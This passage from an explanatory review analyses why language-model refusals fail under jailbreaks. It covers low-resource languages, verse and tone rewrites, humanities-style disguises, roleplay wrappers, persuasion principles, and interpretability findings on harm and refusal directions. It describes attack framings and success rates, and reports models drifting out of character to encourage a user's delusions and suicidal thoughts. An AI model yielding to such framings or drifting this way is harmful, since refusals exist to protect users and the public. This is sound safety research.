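Coverage explains why refusals fail in these languages, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers have studied this by examining activations, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text at each stage of its computation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models still represented requests in lower-resource languages as harmful, though they refused them less often. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026)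 reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal for most pairs of model and language. Together, these results suggest that the link from harm to refusal is mainly what fails to carry over. This fits the coverage explanation if a model can notice the harm in a request without recognizing the request as one to refuse.

### Poems and tones of voice

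Changing a prompt's style is a stricter test of coverage than using codes or rare languages, because the text can still be in ordinary English. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, both in prose and after a model had turned them into verse. The attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse. A separate set of 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time.

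Verse raised the rate from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. All these companies pretrain on very broad collections of text, so broad pretraining doesn't make a large increase unavoidable, and what a company does afterwards seems to matter a great deal.

Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models often refused more of the handwritten poems than larger ones from the same provider. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 10% of them, GPT-5 mini to 5% and GPT-5 nano to none. Perhaps the smaller models couldn't decipher the metaphors, as GPT-3.5 couldn't decipher Base64. But there were only 20 poems, so 5% is a single poem. And on the 1,200 converted prompts, OpenAI's two open models showed the opposite pattern, with gpt-oss-20b giving harmful answers to 23.26% and the larger gpt-oss-120b to 8.94%.

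The experiment doesn't show which feature of a poem is responsible for the result. Verse adds meter, unusual vocabulary, metaphor and often a small story, so it can hide the request's goal as well as change its style. If metaphor is mainly responsible, the result has more in common with the fable in the table above than with a change of style.

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, came closer to changing only the manner of asking. They rewrote 512 harmful prompts in 11 tones, such as polite, fearful and threatening, and tested 16 models. The attack success rate rose most for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, from 7.0% to 64.5% on HarmBench prompts. Fearful, curious and compassionate tones worked best, and hostile or scolding ones were among the least effective.

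Tone does seem to matter, but the effect of any one tone is modest and much smaller than the headline rise. The rewritten HarmBench prompts have an average success rate of about 36% across the 16 models, although no single tone exceeds 13.8% on that set. The 36% makes sense if Panda and Rai counted a request as answered when any of the 11 tones succeeded, which would give the attacker 11 tries instead of the single try with the plain prompt. The plain prompts averaged about 10%, and only the fearful, curious and compassionate tones did better.

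### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

In April 2026, several of the researchers behind the poetry study published a broader test. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, again started from MLCommons prompts, which cover harms from violent crime to bad financial advice. They had the model DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite each prompt while keeping its harmful goal, then placed the result in a template that gives the model a scholarly task. There are five kinds of rewriting:

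- a science-fiction tale for the model to analyze as a folklorist would
- dense administrative language for it to translate into clearer terms
- a fragmented text whose hidden meaning it must reconstruct
- an archaic theological debate for it to settle
- a rambling memoir whose narrator it must psychoanalyze

The benchmark has 7,047 items, and the researchers ran it on 31 models. Three models judged each response as safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded about 55% of the time, ranging from 36.83% for the memoirs to 64.68% for the theological debates. (The abstract puts the overall figure at 55.75% and the results section at 55.14%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.)

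The success rate was similar across subjects, at 57.47% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56.46% for cyberattacks and 54.71% for harmful manipulation. This supports the coverage explanation, because a gap in refusal training for particular ways of asking should affect many subjects.

Rates again varied widely between providers. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten prompts, at 16.73%, followed by those of the Chinese company MiniMax, at 29.24%. OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen were at about 42%, and several providers were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models again did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did worse than the other two.

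These results show that rewriting can defeat refusals in models that almost always refuse the plain version. They don't show that style is the cause, because every rewritten prompt also includes an analytical task. The researchers added the task to compete with refusal as well as to disguise the request. A comparison with the poetry study suggests that the task may matter a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the converted poems but 25.5% of the humanities prompts, and the rates for gpt-oss-120b were 8.94% and 55.6%. But the two studies used different rewritings and partly different judges, so the comparison can't settle how much the task matters. Testers could measure the effects of style and task separately by sending the plain requests with the analytical task and the rewritten texts without it.

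The judging also leaves some doubt about the exact size of the gap. All three judges were among the 31 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had also written the prompts. The judges were instructed to mark a response unsafe whenever they were uncertain. This rule probably raises the rate of unsafe verdicts more for rewritten prompts than for plain ones, because a long essay on an invented theological dispute is harder to judge than a short refusal of a plain request. The judges also saw only the response, not the original request, so they couldn't check whether the response fulfilled it. These problems could account for some of the 51-point gap, though it would be surprising if they accounted for most of it.

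The benchmark also has no harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so Anthropic's low rate could come from better recognition of harm, more refusals of odd prompts, or both.

### Combining familiar framings

If refusal training teaches a model to handle particular kinds of prompts, the model might handle two framings separately and still fail when they appear together. There are too many combinations for developers to cover easily.

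Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this idea on gpt-oss-20b with three familiar elements. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with one element to 71.4% with all three. These percentages are less precise than they look because they count the categories of harm in which the attack succeeded. The test had 70 prompts in seven categories, so the rise is from one category to five.

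One pair of elements did as well as all three, so the third added nothing measurable. The breakdown includes a result for only one element on its own, so it doesn't show that the model could resist each of the others separately. Earlier tests by Wei and colleagues, in 2023, found a larger difference in the same direction. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, while Base64, one of its parts, succeeded on 34%.

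A gap in coverage would produce these results, but so would other causes. Shida and colleagues themselves suggest that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning about safety. Combined prompts also give the model more instructions to satisfy, any of which might make it less likely to refuse. Researchers could separate these causes by training a model to refuse some pairs of techniques and then testing it on pairs it hasn't seen. If coverage is the main problem, the model should improve most on the pairs it trained on, even when the unseen pairs are no more demanding.

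### Requests that stay in plain words

Many successful framings leave the harmful request undisguised. For example, a user can cast the model as the family's cook and then ask for the recipe in plain English. Reading this request takes no rare skill, and it contains all the words that usually lead to a refusal. So a shortage of refusal examples in codes, rare languages or verse can't explain why the model answers.

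A defender of the coverage explanation can reply that a model learns to refuse whole prompts, so refusals of one-line questions may not extend to a page of story that ends with the same question. Results from Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, offer some support. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful roleplay. Three roleplay prompts that worked on at least half of the requests to GPT-4 mostly failed against Claude. (The paper's text gives their success rate as 0%, but its results table shows 9% for one of them.) Yet the same model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests under a combination of other techniques, so it seems to have been safe mainly against the form that its training had covered.

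Even this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same roleplay prompts, so it may have learned to reject those prompts without judging what they asked for. Wei and colleagues also couldn't inspect any commercial model's training, and they call their confirmation indirect.

Stretching "coverage" to include stories and roles also makes the explanation harder to test. If every framing that works counts as one that training missed, the explanation fits any result. Researchers can test it only if they name the missing form in advance, add refusals in that form to the training data, and check whether the model improves more on that form than on others. Li and colleagues did this for a code. Doing it for roleplay would also require harmless stories, to check that the model hadn't just learned to refuse fiction.

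Limited coverage also doesn't explain why some added instructions work far better than others when the prompts are equally unusual in form. That pattern fits better with competing objectives, the other cause Wei and colleagues proposed.

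## Second explanation: roleplay turns the model's other aims against refusal

Competing objectives, the other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed, can explain why a model answers a request written in plain words. If the model is playing the plum cake family's cook and breaks character to apologize as an AI assistant, it follows its instructions badly and continues the scene implausibly. The model must therefore either give a forbidden answer or respond in a way that the rest of its training has made unlikely.

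### Changing only the instructions

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 by adding harmless-looking instructions to harmful prompts. In one test, they told the model to begin its answer with an eager phrase. Instruction training makes the model likely to write the phrase, and pretraining then makes it likely to answer, because refusals rarely follow eager openings in ordinary text. In another test, they set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal.

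Both tests had a control. When the researchers replaced the eager phrase with a simple greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When they reversed the style rules so that the prompt invited apologies, it gave no harmful answers to any of the requests. The controls were about as unusual in form as the originals, so limited coverage can't easily explain the difference.

### Staying in character is a trained skill

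Roleplay has many legitimate uses, such as games and practice conversations for trainee therapists, and a model that keeps breaking character is bad at them. *Deep Persona* (2026), a framework for building and testing role-playing systems, makes staying in character a criterion. In one test, the evaluator asks a persona who has come for therapy to do something unrelated, such as bake a cake. The persona fails if it supplies a recipe or gives a standard refusal. When the evaluator is abusive, the persona should react in keeping with its psychology rather than with a stock safety message, as long as the content stays within the simulation's safety limits.

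Training a model to pass such tests teaches it that the assistant's usual refusal is a mistake inside a scene. But the persona passes the cake test by refusing in character, so a model can stay in a role and still refuse. The family's cook, for example, could say that her employers would never forgive her. Roleplay and refusal conflict most when the prompt describes a character who would certainly answer, or when the model has learned to refuse only in the assistant's voice.

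### Characters, scenes, professions and pressure

"Roleplay" covers several framings that create this conflict in different ways.

| Framing | Plum cake version | Why refusing looks like a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The model speaks as the family's cook | It breaks character |
| Fictional scene | The model writes a story in which the cook teaches an apprentice | It leaves the story unfinished |
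| Claimed profession | The user claims to be an archivist | It lets down someone with a job to do |
| Social pressure | The user praises the model or reminds it of a favor | It seems rude or ungrateful |

When a user claims a profession or applies social pressure, the model still answers as the assistant. A claimed profession may also change the right answer, because a real archivist might be entitled to the recipe. The fifth explanation covers this possibility.

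Playing a character and writing a scene seem to differ inside the model as well. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can strengthen or weaken to see what they do. Features for the assistant's habits, such as comforting the user, were often active when the model played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, but almost always inactive when it wrote a story. Another feature, which makes the writing more immersive, was active in over 90% of roleplay samples and every requested story, but in only 7.7% of ordinary assistant samples.

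The researchers conclude that a persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds to it, while a story character lacks that core. If refusal is part of that core, a story might weaken refusal more than a persona does. The study can't confirm this, because its prompts expressed emotions and didn't ask for anything harmful.

### The model as a mixture of speakers

Roleplay can also be described in terms of pretraining. The training text contains the words of many people and fictional characters, and a model has to infer from the context what kind of speaker comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model maintains many characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and that each new line rules some of them out.

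They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, the polite assistant and the villain that appears in a jailbreak are both among the many characters the model can produce, so the jailbreak doesn't expose a villain hidden behind the assistant.

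Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, which have had no refusal training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar picture mathematically for trained models. It treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved speaker and an ill-behaved one. Training makes the ill-behaved speaker improbable, but a prompt can make it probable again.

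Suppose the unsafe speaker starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The user then writes a sentence that the unsafe speaker would be ten times as likely to produce as the safe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise tenfold to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second such sentence raises the probability to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. A page of story can contain dozens of sentences, so even a speaker that starts out very improbable could become the most likely one.

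### What the theorem proves

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. Their main theorem says that if the unsafe speaker's average score is γ or worse, some prompt will bring the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any positive ε. They also give a number of sentences that is enough:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Here α is the unsafe speaker's starting probability, and β is a lower limit on how much evidence each of its sentences provides on average. If each sentence is ten times likelier under the unsafe speaker, β is ln 10, or about 2.3. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.6, so four sentences are enough. If better training cuts α by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, the formula gives 7.6, so the attacker needs eight sentences, only four more than before.

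Other theorems in the paper cover common defenses. A system prompt that encourages good behavior raises the number of sentences an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also make the attack harder, because they are evidence that the safe speaker is producing the text.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of two speakers, but the theorem needs an unsafe speaker with three special properties:

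- Its starting probability is above zero.
- It behaves badly on average after every possible prompt.
- Its sentences keep providing evidence against the safe speaker, however long the text becomes.

Real models may have no such speaker. Refusal training can teach a model how to respond to particular prompts, including menacing ones, so a villainous message from the user doesn't necessarily make a harmful reply more likely. A character who misbehaves in most conversations may also behave well when the user asks for something dangerous. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists and bounds the length needed, not that an ordinary roleplay is such a prompt.

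Wolf and colleagues also tested Llama 2 13B Chat. To create the unsafe speaker, they trained a version of the model to make disagreeable statements. They then fed its sentences to the original chat model, which began to behave badly after about three, close to their theoretical estimate. Adding a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the estimate, but disagreeable statements are very different from dangerous instructions.

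More surprisingly, they found that the estimated β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model, which had no safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, so each bad sentence in a prompt has a larger effect.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the mixture idea in another way. They measured how quickly models began to imitate harmful behavior as prompts included more examples of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but not the model's ability to pick it up from examples, as the mixture view predicts. But in tests on small models trained from scratch, other simple curves fitted the results about as well as the Bayesian one, which was better only at using results from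 short prompts to predict behavior on long ones. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that a model weighs up possible speakers.

### The assistant's place among other characters

Researchers can also look for the assistant character in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and again as the default assistant. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

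They then tried 1,100 pairings of a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. The three models gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of the pairings, compared with 0.5–4.5% of the questions alone. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end greatly reduced the harmful responses. The models usually still engaged with the question but steered it toward something harmless. The reduction is causal evidence that moving away from the default character contributes to the failure.

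A role's distance from the assistant only partly predicts whether the model will respond harmfully. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, let it answer an unrelated question and then asked it something harmful. Responses were more often harmful when the first answer was further from the assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful responses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) similarly found that a roleplay framing adds its own component to a model's activations, separate from the refusal component.

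### Drift without a jailbreak

A model can also drift from its default assistant character without anyone trying to make it. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or editing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In case studies, models that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions and, in one conversation, suicidal thoughts.

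Ordinary questions could reverse the movement. One prompt cast Qwen as a dealer in illegal stock tips, and it answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for some everyday explanations, the model returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful question in half the runs. The mixture view allows for this, since ordinary questions are evidence for the ordinary assistant. But the user's latest message alone predicted the model's position well, which fits less well with the idea that evidence builds up over the whole conversation.

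Results may differ in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of drift in long coding sessions, tested a remedy that combined a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant with an example of the required format. The remedy raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four formats that the example hadn't been designed for. A placebo with the same structure but no reminder did equally well, so the reminder probably didn't cause the improvement.

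### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which sets a floor on the model's position along the axis. If the floor is 5, the method adds 2 in the assistant's direction when the model is at 3 and changes nothing when it is at 6. Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

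About 40% of the harmful responses remained, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of test, which may make the result look a little better than it is. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or acting. This matters because requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant persona. A floor strict enough to stop a model from playing the villain could therefore make it worse at helping a novelist. The study also didn't include reasoning models or the most capable commercial models.

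The method doesn't carry over easily to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Spanish scored 0.911 against English and Swahili scored 0.378, while two separate English measurements scored 0.969 against each other. The model's ordinary answers in all 30 other languages fell below the floor set for English, so capping would have altered them unnecessarily.

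Languages with less text on the web tended to start further from the assistant end, nearer to roleplay. This may partly explain why refusals are weaker in them. If so, limited coverage and competing objectives aren't fully separate explanations, because limited training in a language could also leave the assistant's character less firmly established there.

### The Wharton persuasion experiments

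Social pressure is a useful test of this explanation because it can work without a character or a story. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tried seven classic principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 33.3% with control prompts that left out the principle to 72.0% with prompts that used it.

In one of the two requests, a very mild one, the user asked the model to insult them. In the other, the user asked how to make a restricted drug. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

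In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger study on three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It used 126,000 conversations, all about making regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

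| Principle | Insult, 2025: control | With principle | Substances, 2026: control | With principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an expert is involved | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment: the model has already agreed to something smaller | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favor | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
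| Scarcity: time is short | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof: others do the same | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity: the two sides share a bond | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

The later effect was 16 points, less than half the earlier effect of about 39. Meincke and colleagues suggest two reasons. The newer models sometimes remarked on the user's flattery in their reasoning, and the first study used an easier request, the insult. The second reason is weak, because compliance with the drug request in 2025 rose by 38 points, almost as much as for the insult. Better models are a likelier cause, but the prompts also changed between the studies.

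The researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes discussed, and many of the control prompts already contained a role or an unusual format, so the 35.3% isn't an estimate of how often these models answer harmful requests in general. Persuasion has the most room to show an effect in such borderline cases. The rise from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1.9. If the same factor applied to a request that a model answers 1% of the time, the rate would rise only to about 1.9%. The factor may differ for such requests, but the calculation shows why a 16-point increase here needn't mean a 16-point increase for requests that models nearly always refuse.

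The commitment results fit the competing objectives explanation best. A model that has just answered a similar question would be inconsistent if it refused the next one, and commitment had the largest effect in the 2026 study. The other principles are harder to interpret. For example, a claim that students often ask the same thing pressures the model, but it also suggests an innocent purpose. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, and they warn against ranking the principles because so much depends on the wording.

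### What the explanation predicts in advance

Critics can object that the competing-objectives explanation fits any jailbreak after the fact. Every prompt contains some instruction, so whenever a jailbreak succeeds, someone can claim that the aim of following instructions outweighed safety. The explanation is useful only if it predicts which prompts will work.

This explanation predicts that a prompt's demands should matter even when its form stays the same. Wei and colleagues' results with reversed rules fit that prediction, as does the comparison between the angel and the demon. A stricter test would use prompts of the same length and style to compare a boastful cook with a secretive one. If the model gave away the recipe equally often in both roles, the role would be working in some other way, perhaps as a distraction.

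The explanation also predicts that models will become easier to jailbreak through roleplay as they get better at staying in character, unless their training teaches them when to refuse while in character. Researchers could test this by training a model only on harmless roleplay. If the prediction is right, harmful answers should increase much more for roleplay requests than for plain ones.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed that training can give a model a lasting character, which prompts then bring out. If so, training on a malicious character should spread bad behavior more widely than training on wrong answers, a trigger phrase should be able to switch the character on, and prompts that suit the character should work better as jailbreaks on a model that has learned it. Results on two small open models matched all three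 predictions, and the models kept their general knowledge. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to have a malicious character, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary skill at roleplay weakens refusal.

Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models trained the same way would still have the problem, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. Changing the rewards should therefore help. OpenAI multiplied the scores when training GPT-5, so a good performance can't make up for a severely harmful answer if the grader recognizes the harm. If roleplay still succeeds, the cause may be habits left over from earlier training, or a failure to connect the harm in a request with the decision to refuse.

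## Third explanation: the model detects the harm but does not act on it

A model may answer a harmful request even though its activations represent the request as harmful. Suppose a user asks for the recipe while the model is playing the plum cake family's cook. According to this explanation, the model represents the request much as it would outside the roleplay, but this representation affects its response less than usual.

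The model's answer alone can't confirm this explanation, because the model complies whether it misses the harm or detects it without refusing. Researchers therefore compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests. "Detect" here means only that these activations differ consistently, not that the model is aware of the harm or objects to it.

### How researchers find a direction

For each token, the model computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, at each of a few dozen layers. Researchers find a direction for harm the same way they find the Assistant Axis. At one layer, they subtract the average activation for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones.

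If each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). An activation with a larger first number would look more like that of a harmful request, and the second number would make no difference. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, then divides it by its length, which would turn (4, 0) into (1, 0).

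The two groups of prompts can differ in more than harm. If the harmful ones mention weapons and the harmless ones mention homework, the direction will partly reflect the subject. Matched pairs, such as a request for the family's secret plum cake recipe and a request for an ordinary plum cake recipe, reduce this problem.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests how much the wording matters by training classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones matched for vocabulary and sentence structure. A classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used the model's activations scored 0.99, so the activations carried information about harm that the surface features didn't.

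A signal that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts may still have no effect on the model's behavior. In the same study, one internal quantity separated them almost perfectly, but the model refused just as often when the researchers held that quantity constant. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and seeing whether its answers change.

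### From one direction to two

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, taking activations from the end of the prompt, after the user's request. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adding the resulting direction to harmless requests made models refuse them. Weakening the direction made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the direction helps cause refusal.

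Later studies suggest that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 refusal directions and reports that steering along different ones tends to produce different kinds of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) confirms that one direction separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. But harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those it answered, so this direction doesn't seem to explain over-refusal.

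Research on the refusal direction also left open whether a model represents harm separately from its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this by comparing two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers that close the user's turn.

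At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model answered still resembled the ones it refused. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, and the same answered requests resembled harmless ones that it answered. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

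Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two directions apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, steering along either one should have produced "Certainly".

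A reader of the team's LessWrong post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction's name describes its function, and that the direction may only make refusal words more likely. This weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to decline, but it doesn't affect the main result that a model's answer about harm can change separately from its tendency to produce refusal words.

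The post adds that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. "Harmfulness" may therefore be a set of related signals, so a model could detect one kind of harm well and fail to detect another.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was generally weak in jailbreaks, but that in some kinds the harmfulness signal stayed strong enough that they could build a detector from it. This was early evidence for the third explanation. However, a jailbreak can differ from a plain request in length, subject and wording all at once, so a stronger test would compare the same requests inside and outside the same roleplay.

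### The same requests with and without roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran this test on four open models. They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 400 from HarmBench. For each, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output.

They also wrote four roleplay wrappers, fixed texts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. All four give the model a professional role and leave the request undisguised. The researchers could then compare harmful and harmless versions of a request, each with and without the same wrapper.

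| Model | AdvBench: refused when plain | In roleplay | HarmBench: refused when plain | In roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, the average refusal rate across the four wrappers ranged from 0% to 10.4%. Qwen3 had the highest refusal rate on plain requests in both benchmarks, but it never refused a wrapped one.

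For Llama and the two Qwen models, the two conditions differed in their system message as well as the roleplay. The plain requests came with a short system message describing the model as a helpful assistant and the wrapped requests didn't, which could have contributed to the fall in refusals. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions differed only in the wrapper, and its refusals also fell sharply. A later part of the study kept the system message the same throughout and found a similar fall.

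### Measuring how much of the signal remains

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, both at the request itself and at the few tokens that introduce the assistant's answer, which the model reads just before it starts writing. At each place, they averaged the activations over many requests of each kind and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

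Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference for the same requests inside a wrapper. The projection score measures how much of r remains in δ:

⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The denominator is the squared length of r. A score of 1 means the whole difference remains along the original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it does.

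Suppose r = (4, 0), so its squared length is 16. If δ = (3.1, 1) at the request, the dot product is 4 × 3.1 + 0 × 1 = 12.4, and the score is 12.4 / 16, or about 0.78. If δ = (0.4, 0.9) at the start of the answer, the score is 1.6 / 16 = 0.10. The wrapped requests still differ by 0.9 in the second number, but this doesn't affect the score because plain requests don't differ there.

The measured scores were close to these invented ones. The table gives the range of scores across Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, with scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It includes only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly.

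| Benchmark | Response in roleplay | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No longer refuses | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Still refuses | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | No longer refuses | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Still refuses | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The score at the request was about the same whether or not the model still refused, but at the start of the answer it was clearly lower when the model stopped refusing. The third explanation predicts this pattern, which Chowdhury and colleagues call "safety-relay attenuation". The relay is the proposed link between a model's representation of harm and its refusal.

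A low score could mean that the difference had shrunk or that its direction had changed, and both happened. For AdvBench requests that the three models stopped refusing, the difference at the start of the answer was 17% to 29% of its original length, and its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.35 and 0.53.

High harm scores at the request and low scores at the start of the answer don't prove that a signal was lost between them, and they are weaker evidence of it than they seem. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after a request can't change the activations at the request. The score there would stay high even if those instructions had removed every trace of harm from later activations. The persona and the opening of the scenario do come before the request, so they could have changed its activations more than they did.

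The difference between refused and answered requests avoids this problem because it compares scores at the same place. Some wrappers left few refused requests to compare, sometimes fewer than five. The difference remained when Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis using only wrappers with at least 5, 10 or 20 refused requests, and again when they used one shared reference direction for both groups.

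The researchers found the same pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2% under one wrapper. They also found it with roleplay prompts that other models had written. All these models are open, and most are small. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of commercial models, so nobody has shown whether the strongest models fail at the same point.

### Eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions

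Chowdhury and colleagues then split each wrapper into three parts. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment, the scenario introduces the request as part of a scene, and the closing instructions state the task, the rules and the format of the answer. In a plum cake version, the persona could be the family's cook, the scenario could be a lesson with an apprentice, and the closing instructions could describe the lesson the model should write.

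Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The researchers tested all eight on 257 AdvBench requests and 200 HarmBench requests. The table averages results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The two columns don't add up to 100% because some responses were neither refusals nor harmful help.

| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
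|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No single part had a large effect. The scenario alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 percentage points, and the closing instructions alone raised it by 12.5. If these effects simply added to the 13.9% baseline, the two together would give a rate of 31.8%. The measured rate was 65.8%, about twice as high.

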